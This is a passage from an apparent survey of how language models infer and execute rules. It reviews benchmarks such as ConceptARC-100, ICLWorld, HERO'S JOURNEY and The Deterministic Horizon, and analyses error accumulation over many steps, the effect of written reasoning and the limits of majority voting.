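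The graders' figures support this reading. o3 stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid in about 20% of its image puzzles, yet graders found a mismatch between grid and rule in fewer than 3% of the cases they could assess. They must have counted many wrong grids as faithful applications of the stated rule. So the drop from 40.0% to 29.2% cannot be read as an application gap like the one in 2023.

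The effects of reasoning effort and Python support the same conclusion. Without Python, more reasoning did not improve o3's accuracy on images, which was 6.7% at low effort and 5.6% at medium. Adding Python at medium effort raised it to 29.2%, probably because o3 could then use image-processing software to read the grid.

### Ten test inputs for each rule

Most ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. The set has only three test inputs per rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 rules and ten test inputs for each. They tested eight reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, all with reasoning switched on.

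Of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had the highest raw accuracy, averaging 63.48% on individual items. But the highest task accuracy, the share of tasks in which a model solved all ten inputs, was below 24%. Requiring ten correct answers is a severe test. If every item had an independent 63.48% chance of success, a model would solve all ten in only about 1% of tasks. The errors are therefore heavily concentrated in certain tasks.

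These scores measure consistency. Mondorf and colleagues scored only the finished grids, not any stated rules, so a failed task could mean a wrong rule or a slip in applying the right one. For example, a model could get eight of ten inputs right by using a slightly wrong rule that fails on the other two, or by using the right rule and slipping twice. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to collect a written rule for each task and run it as code on all ten inputs.

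### Recognising a rule and acting on it

In newer tests the model has to act on a rule. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents (models that operate software or robots by themselves) on tasks with three alternative rules each. One task is to rewrite three customers' notification drafts and send them back. Under one rule the agent capitalises the first letter of every word, and under another it puts the first letter in lower case and the rest in capitals. The agent learns the rule from a text description or a video.

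For part of the benchmark, the researchers compared what agents knew with what they did. After watching the video and before acting, the agent answered a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate branch of the conversation, so that its answer could not affect the run. A program then checked the files, messages or other records the agent left behind.

On 37 computer-use tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the rule questions correctly and completed 57.7% of the matching runs. It completed only 14 tasks (37.8%) under all three rules, but this is a much stricter count than the 97.3%, since one failure under any rule loses the whole task. Astra completed 18, 18 and 28 tasks under the individual rules, so it could have completed at most 18 under all three. It is fairer to compare the 97.3% with the 57.7% of runs completed. The agents also picked rules from a list, which is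 easier than writing them, so they recognised rules but did not state them.

A large part of the 40-point difference probably comes from operating the computer. The agents worked from screenshots and clicked at pixel coordinates. The easy tasks required applying the rule to several objects within one application, while the hard ones made the rule a single step in a longer job across applications. With the rule given as text, Astra completed 88.9% of the easy tasks in the full benchmark and 51.4% of the hard ones. The researchers graded difficulty by the amount of work, separately from the rule, so the length of the job and the number of actions must account for many of the failures. A person had completed every version through the same interface, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how often a person would make mistakes.

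Astra completed 28 tasks under one rule and 18 under each of the others. The interface is unlikely to explain this difference, because the goal, the software and the starting screen were the same and only the rule changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents have more trouble with rules that depart from what the goal would normally call for. In the number-puzzle game 2048, agents succeeded far more often when the rule was to maximise the score than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner, although the corner rule may simply be harder to play. Lucky guesses play little part in Astra's results, since only 5.4% of its computer-use runs succeeded when it received no rule.

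The difference was even larger with simulated robots. Astra answered 98.0% of the rule questions correctly but completed 19.6% of the runs. In one failed run, it identified the correct order for loading four coloured blocks into a box, but the first block would not settle into place and Astra stopped trying. This was a failure to handle the block, so it is little evidence of whether Astra could follow the rule. All six agents ran at high reasoning effort throughout, so *ICLWorld* provides no evidence on whether reasoning made them better or worse at following rules.

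### Rules and moves in a text game

*HERO'S JOURNEY*, a benchmark by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), is a text game, so it has no screenshots or cameras but still requires a series of actions. The player reads accounts of earlier adventures and works out a hidden rule, such as how a guardian's class and role determine the weapon that defeats it. In this example, the player must then go to the armory, buy the right weapon, travel to the guardian and fight. The hidden rule determines which item the player needs in four of the eight task types, and which extra steps the player must take and when in the other four.

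A model could win by trying every weapon in turn, so the score rewards efficiency. If trying everything would take up to $n$ attempts and the model succeeds on attempt $t$, its efficiency is

$$\frac{n/t - 1}{n - 1}.$$

With five possible weapons, a model scores 1 for succeeding on the first attempt, about 0.17 on the third and 0 on the fifth. The final score is the average efficiency of successful games multiplied by the share of games won. In a separate prompt, the model describes the rule in its own words, and another model grades the description.

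Across six models and eight task types, models that stated the rule better also tended to play more efficiently. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean that both scores put all 48 combinations of model and task in the same order. It was 0.72 for rules about items but only 0.36 for rules about steps, and the 0.36 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Some correlation would appear even if models never used the rules they stated, because stronger models and easier tasks raise both scores. Zheng and colleagues therefore also varied how much evidence for the rule they showed two models. On several tasks, play improved until the evidence was sufficient to determine the rule and then levelled off, which suggests that the models were using something like the rule.

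Having to act in the game usually lowered the models' accuracy, even though there was no screen to click on. When GPT-5.4-mini only had to name the right item or steps, it scored 0.10 higher than in the game for rules about items and 0.27 higher for rules about steps. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.20 higher on items but 0.11 lower on steps, apparently because the game let it try things out. People also lost points in the game, and some mistyped a name or went to the wrong place even though they had found the rule.

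The study includes one test close to step-by-step prompting. ReAct, in which the model writes some reasoning before each action, did not reliably change the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B (the average change was −0.004). The rule search that Qiu and colleagues used in 2023 raised the scores by 0.059, mostly on rules about items. The researchers limited the models to 512 tokens of output, which may have left little room for reasoning.

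### Correct answers with a wrong rule

Some models in *HERO'S JOURNEY* played well without being able to state the rule. On a task where one role overrides the usual choice of weapon, Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.60 for play and zero for its description of the rule, while people averaged 0.78 for play. Copying may account for some of these results, because when there are few items to choose from, a model can succeed fairly often by picking one it has seen in the accounts. On another task, the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B rose and fell with the odds that such copying would succeed.

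*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar pattern. According to *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026), *MIRAGE* tested rule induction and the prediction of new examples separately, and found that models could often predict correctly without having recovered the general rule. GPT-4's results on MiniARC in 2023 look much the same, since it did better working directly from the examples than applying its own rule. In both studies, though, the few examples given may fit several rules, so a model that states a "wrong" rule may have interpreted the examples reasonably.

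Liu, Wan and Liu designed their experiment to remove this doubt. Each input has seven or eight attributes, and each attribute is low, medium or high. A hidden concept determines whether the input is positive. It might require that the first attribute is at least medium and the fifth at most medium, with the others irrelevant. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled inputs. The researchers searched exhaustively and found that only one concept fit the labels in 47 of the 48 sets of 100 and in all the sets of 200.

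The tests covered four models from before the spread of reasoning training, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. When the models predicted directly from the examples, they were right 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the type of concept. When they predicted from the concepts they had stated, they were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. About a third or more of the correct direct predictions became wrong when the models used their stated concepts. The models did much better when given the true concept, so the errors came mainly from the concepts they stated and less from how they applied them.

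The models listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes as relevant on average, which is nearly all of them, and never identified exactly the right set, even though they had evidently learned enough from the examples to predict well above chance. Asking for a chain of thought did not consistently improve the stated concepts, even when the prompt named the relevant attributes. Step-by-step prompting therefore did not reliably help these models state the right rule, which has to happen before they can apply it.

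Liu, Wan and Liu trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state concepts of one type. The share of concepts it recovered rose from 0% to 96%, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 64% to 50%, no better than guessing. When the researchers trained it on both tasks together, it recovered 97% of the concepts and got 98% of the predictions right. The drop in accuracy after training only on stating concepts may just mean that narrow training damaged the model's ability to answer in any other format. Even so, learning to state the rules did not by itself teach the model to use them when it answered directly.

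## Tests that supply the rule and measure only its execution

Giving a model a correct rule and no examples removes most of the doubt about whether it failed to find the rule or failed to apply it. Any error must come from how the model reads the rule or carries it out.

In tests that supply the rule, reasoning helps most when applying the rule takes many small decisions or when the rule conflicts with what the model normally does. It does not make models reliable on long procedures. On several kinds, models that write out every step lose their place after a few dozen steps, while models with access to a solver do far better. The tests of long procedures did not compare written steps with direct answers under matched conditions, so they don't measure how much writing out the steps helped.

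### What written steps add in theory

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the rule is to follow 100 swaps and say where the ball ends up. Each swap acts on the result of the one before. A model that answers directly has to work through the whole sequence within its fixed number of layers, but a model that writes the ball's position after every swap has to work out only one swap at a time.

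Complexity theory makes this limit precise with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input size, with their width growing at a moderate rate. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers directly and its internal numbers have limited precision. Theorists believe the cup problem is outside TC⁰. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites papers by Merrill and Sabharwal and by groups led by Feng and by Li as showing that a chain of thought extends what transformers can compute from TC⁰ to polynomial time. Polynomial time covers every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

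These results let the number of written steps grow with the problem, and they rely on the widely held but unproven belief that some polynomial-time problems are outside TC⁰. They show only that some setting of the network's parameters would carry out the procedure. Training may not find that setting, and a prompt may not get a trained model to write the right steps. A real model also sometimes writes a wrong step, which the ideal network never does.

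The limit on direct answers applies to procedures that can grow without bound. A large model has dozens of layers, which may be enough for a short procedure, so the theory does not predict that written steps will help with a rule like "keep the first item".

### The cost of length

Every written step is also a chance to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting $n$ steps right is $p^n$. The number of steps a model can complete with probability $s$ is therefore

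$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 69 | 5.1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 513 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the achievable procedure about ten times longer. Two models with similar single-step accuracy, such as 99% and 99.9%, can therefore perform very differently on long tasks. The last column shows how short the procedure must be if the model has to succeed 95% of the time. A model that gets 99% of steps right can then handle only about five steps.

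The same arithmetic can make a small, constant error rate look like a sudden breakdown. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. With 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve the puzzle 94% of the time with six disks (63 moves), 36% of the time with ten (1,023 moves) and 2% of the time with twelve (4,095 moves). The success rate falls because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, while the accuracy per move stays the same.

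Long answers can also exceed a model's token limit. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the ten-disk solution takes over 10,000 tokens. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) cites puzzle experiments by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning models collapsed beyond a certain complexity even though they had enough tokens left. If so, the token limit did not cause the collapse, but small errors adding up still could have, at least on puzzles where the number of moves grows as fast as it does in the Tower of Hanoi. To rule that out, researchers would have to check whether accuracy on single moves falls as the puzzle gets bigger.

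Real steps are rarely independent. A model may correct a mistake, which makes the formula too pessimistic, or an early mistake may make later ones more likely. In a sample of reasoning texts, Guo and colleagues found errors in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. Some of that difference may arise because hard problems produce several errors each, even if one error doesn't cause the next.

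If longer reasoning creates more chances for error, there may be a best length. According to Guo and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer, and that the best length is shorter for more capable models. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, splitting a task into more steps makes each step easier. The error per step is $T/(NM)$, where $T$ is the difficulty of the task, $N$ is the number of steps and $M$ is the capability of the language model.

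A calculation with invented numbers shows how an intermediate number of steps can be best. Suppose $T$ and $M$ are both 1, and every step also carries a fixed 1% chance of a slip. Two steps give a 24% chance of success, eight steps give 31%, and thirty give 26%. Adding steps makes each one easier, but the slips eventually outweigh that benefit. Doubling the model's capability moves the best number of steps from eight to four and raises the chance of success to 56%. A strong model could therefore gain from less reasoning on a task where a weaker one needs more.

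### Keeping track of a changing state

*The Deterministic Horizon* applies this kind of analysis to tasks in which a model must keep an exact record of something that changes at every step. In the main task, the model must rearrange a shuffled list into a given order by swapping neighbouring items, writing out each swap and the resulting list. A program then carries out the swaps and checks whether they produce the target order, so a solution with more swaps than necessary still counts.

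Guo and colleagues generated 5,000 of these puzzles, which needed between 1 and 60 swaps, and gave them to twelve models. The newest was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. In one condition the models wrote out their reasoning, and in another they could call a solver that returned the answer. The table gives the results by minimum number of swaps for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training.

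| GPT-4o | Up to 10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 87.5% | 64.5% | 43.0% | 25.8% | 13.9% | 6.6% |
| With the solver | 94.2% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 89.4% | 86.7% | 82.3% |

The paper's "deterministic horizon" is the number of steps at which accuracy falls to 50%. It was 22 for GPT-4o and ranged from 19 to 31 across all twelve models. Reasoning models did better than GPT-4o but still failed most puzzles needing more than 20 swaps. GPT-4o solved 28.3% of these, DeepSeek-R1 39.7%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the twelve, 42.1%.

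This task tests more than execution, because the model has to choose the swaps as well as carry them out. The solver does both, so the difference between the two rows overstates the effect of misapplying the swaps. Four other tasks in the study come closer to supplying a rule and requiring only its result.

| Task | What the model has to carry out | GPT-4o, written steps | GPT-4o, with a tool | o3-mini, written steps | o3-mini, with a tool |
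|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSA-Sim | 10–100 moves between 4, 8 or 16 states, following given transitions | 31.2% | 91.2% | 44.8% | 95.3% |
| ArithChain | 5–50 additions, subtractions and multiplications on numbers of up to six digits | 26.4% | 88.3% | 39.6% | 93.8% |
| CircuitTrace | 5–50 layers of logic gates | 29.7% | 90.1% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| CodeProbe | 5–40 lines of Python without loops | 27.8% | 89.2% | 41.2% | 94.1% |

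The first task is the most informative because the model has to remember only which of at most 16 states it is in and look up the next one. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell to 50% at 21 steps, about the same as on the swap puzzles, where it had to rewrite a list of up to 16 items each time. So having to find the solution cannot explain all of the difficulty with the swaps.

The transcripts also point to errors of execution. Guo and colleagues classified 2,847 failed attempts across all their tasks. In 35%, the model put an item in the wrong place, and in 27% it chose a legal operation but carried it out incorrectly. For example, swapping the second and third items of [1, 3, 4, 2, 5] gives [1, 4, 3, 2, 5], but one model wrote [1, 4, 2, 3, 5]. In another 21% the model announced success too early, and in 11% it got stuck in a loop. These last two are failures to monitor progress toward the target,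 and a task that tested only execution would partly avoid them.

### Whether the error rate grows with each step

Guo and colleagues argue that each step is harder than the one before, because the model's attention is spread over more and more text. They model the error rate at step $i$, given that all earlier steps were right, as

$$\varepsilon(i) = \varepsilon_0 + \gamma' i.$$

The chance of completing $m$ steps without error is the product of all the terms $1 - \varepsilon(i)$. Because $1 - x$ is never more than $e^{-x}$, the product is at most

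$$\exp\left(-m\varepsilon_0 - \gamma' \, \frac{m(m+1)}{2}\right).$$

For GPT-4o, the fitted values are $\varepsilon_0 = 0.02$ and $\gamma' = 0.001$. The error rate starts at about 2% and reaches 5% by step 30. The bound falls to 50% at 22 steps, whereas with a constant 2% error rate it would take 34 steps to fall that far.

The growing error rate fits the data much better than a constant one, but the swap puzzles cannot show why it grows. Puzzles that need more swaps tend to have longer lists, since a list of eight items never needs more than 28 swaps. Longer lists are harder to copy, which could raise the error rate even if attention worked equally well throughout. The other tasks keep the state the same size and give similar horizons, but a constant error rate of about 3% per step would also produce a horizon of 21, so these results don't rule out list length as the cause.

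The evidence about attention is weak. In five models whose internals the researchers could inspect, accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out, with correlations of −0.68 to −0.74. Accuracy and attention spread both change as the reasoning gets longer, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. By the paper's estimate, the measured spread explains only about a tenth of the growth in the error rate. Shortening the context window of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 reduced its horizon only from 28 steps to 27, so the models were not simply running out of context.

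The horizon is also only a rough summary of a model's ability. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B solved nearly the same share of puzzles needing more than 20 swaps (28.3% and 27.8%), yet their horizons were 22 and 28. A horizon set at 50% accuracy is also a poor guide to how many steps a model can execute dependably. By the same formula, GPT-4o would be 95% reliable for only two or three steps.

### Whether longer reasoning caused the failures

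The paper's experiments do not establish its claim that extended reasoning causes these failures. Accuracy fell as the puzzles needed more steps, but there was no direct-answer condition, so it is unknown whether the models would have done better by writing less. A model that had to give 30 correct swaps without writing any intermediate lists might do far worse.

The changes to the prompt suggest the opposite, if anything. Telling the models that longer, more careful reasoning was welcome raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points, which could be chance. Telling them the minimum number of swaps raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points, perhaps because it helped them know when to stop. Both gains were much smaller than the gain from the solver, which raised the twelve models' accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%.

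Training on correct solutions helped little on the long puzzles. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points on puzzles of up to 10 swaps but by only 0.9 points on those of more than 20. They take this as a sign of a limit built into the architecture. One small model and 5,000 examples can't establish that, as they partly acknowledge, because more data or a bigger model might have helped more.

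The output limit probably caused few of the failures. The software cut off visible text at 8,192 tokens, but GPT-4o used about 1,850 on average for a swap puzzle. The researchers sampled 2,880 failed attempts and excluded only 12 for truncated text or a timed-out request. The limit could still matter for the longest puzzles, and the researchers did not record how often it did overall.

### Long chains of if-then rules

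Islam and colleagues report that most of the sixteen open-weight models they tested were still nearly perfect on chains of 128 rules, which would be unexpected if models lose track after about 20 to 30 steps. Their prompts list rules such as "If X0 then X1" and "If X1 then X2", with random, meaningless labels. The prompt then states that X0 holds and asks whether the last item in the chain is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The researchers used 20 prompts for each length and excluded any trial in which the model hit a token limit.

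Taken at face value, these scores imply a very low error rate. A model that gets all 128 steps right 95% of the time makes only about one mistake per 2,500 steps. GPT-4o's fitted error rate on the swap puzzles started at about one in 50 and rose from there.

A simpler explanation is that the right answer in this part of the test is always "True", so a model could score 100% by answering "True" whenever the question mentions the end of a chain, without following the links. Results from another part of the test fit this explanation. When the researchers added a premise that contradicted an intermediate link, they counted "Indeterminate" as correct, and the instruction-tuned models scored close to zero. But the prompt had no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, so the models could also have scored this low because they interpreted the options differently.

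Chains with a missing link would help distinguish executing the rules from merely recognising the pattern. If the rule from X63 to X64 is absent, X128 no longer follows, but a model that merely recognises the pattern will still answer "True". Without such cases, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that models can execute 128 steps. The scores also do not show that written steps are unnecessary, although the instruction-tuned models had a short output limit and probably wrote little before answering.

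Even if the models followed the links, the task was easier than tracking swaps. They had to hold only one fact at a time, each rule applied once, and nothing written earlier had to change.

### One short rule and fifteen words

Reasoning can help a great deal even when no step depends on an earlier one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "has at least eight letters". In the first condition, the model had to list every word that satisfied the rule. In the second, it judged the words one at a time. In the third, a test with a symbolic interpreter, it wrote the rule as a short Python function, and the software applied the function to the list.

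The score is F1, which penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions. It equals twice the number of correct words listed, divided by the number of words listed plus the number that should have been listed. If five words qualify and the model lists four, three of them correct, its F1 is 6/9, or 0.67.

| Model | Lists the words | Judges each word | Writes the rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
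| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.673 | 0.932 | – |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 0.976 | 0.984 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.881 | 0.961 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low reasoning effort | 0.964 | 0.999 | – |

The Qwen models turned the rule into working code almost perfectly, so they had evidently read it correctly, but they could not apply it to 15 words in one go. Qwen2.5-14B scored more than 50 F1 points lower when it listed the words itself than when Python ran its code. This difference is almost purely an application gap, because the prompt supplies the rule and the interpreter makes almost no mistakes.

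Some of the gap came from the format of the answer. Of the words the smallest model wrote, 42% were not on the list. When Chen and colleagues replaced the free list with a form that had a box for every word, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 0.396 to 0.528 under that comparison's settings. This was still well below the 0.761 it scored when judging the same words separately, so copying errors and stopping too early explain only part of the gap.

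Reasoning shrank the gap between listing and judging from 0.259 to 0.008 (indistinguishable from zero) for GPT-5.1, and from 0.080 to 0.035 for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning on 120 lists and the other settings on 240, but GPT-5.1's improvement is too large for the choice of lists to explain.

They suggest that the models used the extra text to check the words one by one. That is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 scored higher when it reasoned and listed the words (0.976) than when it judged them one at a time without reasoning (0.932). Reasoning must also have improved the individual checks. These rules concern letters, but models read tokens that often span several letters, so spelling out a word could make its letters easier to count.

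The result also makes it harder to explain simply why GPT-4 did worse on ACRE, the Blicket dataset, when told to reason step by step. Applying an ACRE rule also means checking a few objects against a short rule. But the word lists require 15 separate yes-or-no decisions, whereas an ACRE answer combines the objects' labels into one verdict, and some of those labels are "undetermined". The models also differ, since GPT-4 received a generic instruction in 2023, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 have built-in reasoning.

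### Working out what a program should return

Reasoning was less dependable when the rule was a description in ordinary language. In another experiment from *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models read the description of a Python function and wrote a test suite, a program that runs the function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. To write each expected result, a model itself has to apply the description to the input.

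Of 164 test suites written by Qwen2.5-14B, only 20.7% accepted a solution known to be correct. In 70% of cases, the suite ran properly but rejected that solution because the model's expected results were wrong. Chen and colleagues kept the model's inputs and replaced its wrong expected results with the correct solution's actual outputs. This raised the share of usable suites to 69.0%, and those suites still rejected 94.6% of faulty programs, which shows that the model had chosen good inputs but often got their results wrong.

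Some of those bad results may reflect misreading rather than faulty execution. The suites that still failed after the repair all contained invented requirements, such as an error message that the description never mentions. A short formal rule is much less likely to be misread in this way than a paragraph of prose.

On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's test suites from 0.650 to 0.864, but GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.558 to 0.477. This drop is within the range of chance, so it is safer to say that reasoning did not help GPT-5.1 than that it did harm. Both models became better at judging whether a given program was correct. The difference may arise because extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to think of requirements that the description does not contain, although the data do not establish this.

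### Deliberately applying a wrong rule

Most of the rules discussed so far agree with what a model would do anyway. Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MALRULELIB*, tested rules that conflict with it. They collected 101 systematic mistakes that students make in mathematics, such as assuming that $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} = a + b$, and wrote a program for each one. The model receives a description of a mistake and a new problem, and must give the answer a student making that mistake would reach. For $\sqrt{x^2 + 4}$ at $x = 3$, the expected answer is 5, not $\sqrt{13}$.

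The nine models solved 65.7% of the underlying problems correctly but gave the expected wrong answer only 32.3% of the time. The obvious difference is familiarity. Models have seen the correct method many times and are rewarded in training for correct answers, so they may revert to that method or correct the student instead of imitating the mistake. The share of wrong predictions that were the correct mathematical answer would show how often this happened. The length of the procedure cannot explain the gap, at least in the square-root example, because adding 3 and 2 takes fewer steps than the correct calculation.

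The closest thing to a test of reasoning is a comparison of two Qwen models of the same size, only one of which is a reasoning model.

| Model | Solves the problem correctly | Applies a described mistake | Infers the mistake from one example and applies it to a new type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 69.8% | 30.6% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-80B Think | 70.1% | 53.9% | 56.4% |

The two models are practically equal on ordinary problems, but the reasoning model is 23 points ahead on described mistakes. With about 5,000 problems, that difference is far too large to be chance. The models were trained separately, so other parts of their training might contribute to it. The conventional model was also free to write out steps, so the comparison does not test chain of thought against direct answering.

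The last column suggests part of the explanation. The ordinary model did much better with a single example of a student's mistake than with a description in words. The example should not have helped so much if the model's only problem was a reluctance to give wrong answers, so it evidently had trouble turning the description into a definite calculation. A phrase like "distribute the square root over addition" doesn't specify where in the problem to do so. The thinking model did nearly as well with a description as with an example, so its longer reasoning may have gone into working out what the description requires. The comparison is approximate because the example-based test covered only the 77 mistakes that had at least two types of problem.

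These results make it hard to treat the 32.3% as a measure of execution alone. Some of the failures come from vague descriptions, and some would occur on ordinary mathematics problems too, since the models got a third of those wrong. Giving the mistake as a list of exact operations would show how much difficulty remains when the rule is clear.

### Which rules benefit from written steps

Among the factors that might determine when written steps help, the depth of the procedure has the strongest support in theory. If each step needs the result of the previous one, and there are more steps than the network's layers can compute, a direct answer should fail and written steps should help. Nye's scratchpad experiments on sums and program traces fit this prediction. But the recent tests of long procedures do not show where direct answers begin to fail, because *The Deterministic Horizon* always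 asked for written steps and a model could pass the test in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* by always answering "True".

The amount of information to keep track of matters separately from depth. The 15-word lists need no depth, but reasoning helped because it let the model decide on each word before writing the list. Written records can also introduce errors when they are long and change at every step. To swap two items in a list of 16, a model has to copy the other 14 correctly each time. Reasoning is therefore most likely to help with a rule that has several intermediate results, each of them short.

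When a rule is unfamiliar or contradicts normal practice, the model must work out what the rule requires and then keep to it. The Qwen comparison suggests that trained reasoning helps with this. Reasoning can add little when the rule is familiar and takes only one or two steps to apply.

Step-by-step prompting may not help even when a task has nested operations, short intermediate results and an unfamiliar rule. MiniSCAN, the invented-language dataset, has all three, and step-by-step prompting did not help GPT-4 there. When the rule is exact enough to write as code, a program avoids the problem altogether, as it did for even the smallest Qwen model on the word lists.

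## What majority voting can and cannot correct

Majority voting corrects a model's occasional mistakes but not the ones it makes most of the time. If a model usually applies a rule correctly, a vote over many attempts will nearly always return the correct output, but if it usually misapplies the rule in the same way, more votes make the wrong output more likely. This could explain why voting did not help GPT-4 in 2023. Measurements on mathematics and science questions show the same pattern. When some correct outputs are already known, testing candidate rules on those examples can work even when voting fails.

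### An estimate of the most probable answer

For any prompt, a model has some probability of ending with each possible answer. If it reasons first, many different texts can lead to the same answer, so the probability of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ is a sum over every possible reasoning text $r$:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid x).$$

There are far too many texts to add up, but sampling gives an estimate. If three of five samples end in [7], the estimated probability of [7] is 60%. Self-consistency returns the answer with the highest estimate. With enough samples, that is the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct, as Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) prove in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*

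Greedy decoding can miss the model's most probable answer. It might follow one chain of thought that has a probability of 0.2 and ends in [4], while six other chains, each with a probability of 0.1, end in [7]. The most probable answer is [7], at 0.6, and a vote will usually find it. Voting loses this advantage when the model answers directly in one word. There are no chains whose probabilities need adding, so greedy decoding already returns the most probable answer, and a vote can at best match it.

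The random sampling used for voting also introduces errors that greedy decoding avoids, because it sometimes picks an improbable token that spoils the answer. On a 5×5 grid, a fall in accuracy per cell from 99.9% to 99% would cut the share of perfect grids from 98% to 78%, if errors in different cells are independent. Voting has to make up for that loss before it can improve on greedy decoding.

### Two answers and five samples

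Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each sample is correct with probability $p$. Samples drawn separately from the same prompt are independent, so the chance that at least three of five are correct is

$$\binom{5}{3}p^3(1-p)^2 + \binom{5}{4}p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

For $p = 0.6$, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. For $p = 0.4$, each sample gives the wrong answer with probability 0.6, so the vote is correct with probability 1 − 0.683 = 0.317. With 25 samples, the vote is correct with probability 0.846 for $p = 0.6$ and 0.154 for $p = 0.4$.

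If half the items in a test set have $p = 0.6$ and the other half have $p = 0.4$, a single sample gets 50% right on average. A vote over five samples gets (68.3% + 31.7%) / 2, which is also 50%, and so does a vote over any odd number of samples. Greedy decoding on one-word answers gets 50% too, since it is always right on the first half and always wrong on the second. Voting can therefore change the answers without changing raw accuracy.

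Voting can still raise or lower task accuracy. Suppose each task has two test items. If the easy and hard items are in separate tasks, five votes raise task accuracy from 26% to 28%, and it approaches 50% as the number of votes grows. If every task has one easy and one hard item, five votes lower task accuracy from 24% to 22%, and it approaches zero with more votes.

### Many possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one wins the vote if it is more common than any other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, where a vote can still find the correct answer because the wrong ones are spread across many different answers.

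The spread of the wrong answers makes a large difference even with five samples. If each sample is correct with probability 0.4, the vote succeeds as follows (with ties broken at random):

| Wrong answers | Chance that a vote over five is correct |
|---|---|
| All the same | 32% |
| Spread evenly over six alternatives | 60% |
| Never the same twice | 71% |

Long outputs such as grids should be close to the last row when the errors are random slips. A slip can change any of 25 cells to any of several colours, so two samples will rarely contain the same mistake. In the earlier example, where 78% of sampled grids were perfect, a vote over five would be right about 99% of the time. But if the model misunderstands "the yellow object drops" and moves the object sideways, several samples can contain the same wrong grid, even though many different grids are possible.

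### Why voting may have changed nothing in 2023

When GPT-4 applied its own rules, a majority vote over five samples barely changed raw accuracy: 67.5% against 67.6% on MiniSCAN, 66.3% against 65.8% on List Functions, and 9.7% against 10.8% on MiniARC. The explanations below are inferences from the arithmetic, because the published scores don't show the individual votes.

The vote appears to have counted direct answers. If the standard prompt used greedy decoding, it already returned GPT-4's most probable answer, at least on ACRE, where the answer is a single word, so a vote over samples from the same prompt could hardly do better. Lists and grids take many tokens, so greedy decoding can miss the most probable output, but it usually produces that output when the model is confident.

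If the standard prompt used sampling instead, the lack of improvement from voting suggests that GPT-4 repeated its errors. If GPT-4 had a 67.6% chance of success on every MiniSCAN item, voting would have raised accuracy to at least 80%. On MiniARC, a 10.8% chance on every item would have risen to about 16% if no two wrong grids were the same. Voting produced no such gains, so GPT-4 must have got some items right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, unless sampling lowered its accuracy enough to cancel the gain.

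Many of the wrong answers also came from errors in the rules. A model that follows a wrong rule carefully will produce the same wrong output every time, so voting will select that output. On ACRE, if GPT-4 had applied its rules without error, its raw accuracy would have risen by only about five points, to the interpreter's level.

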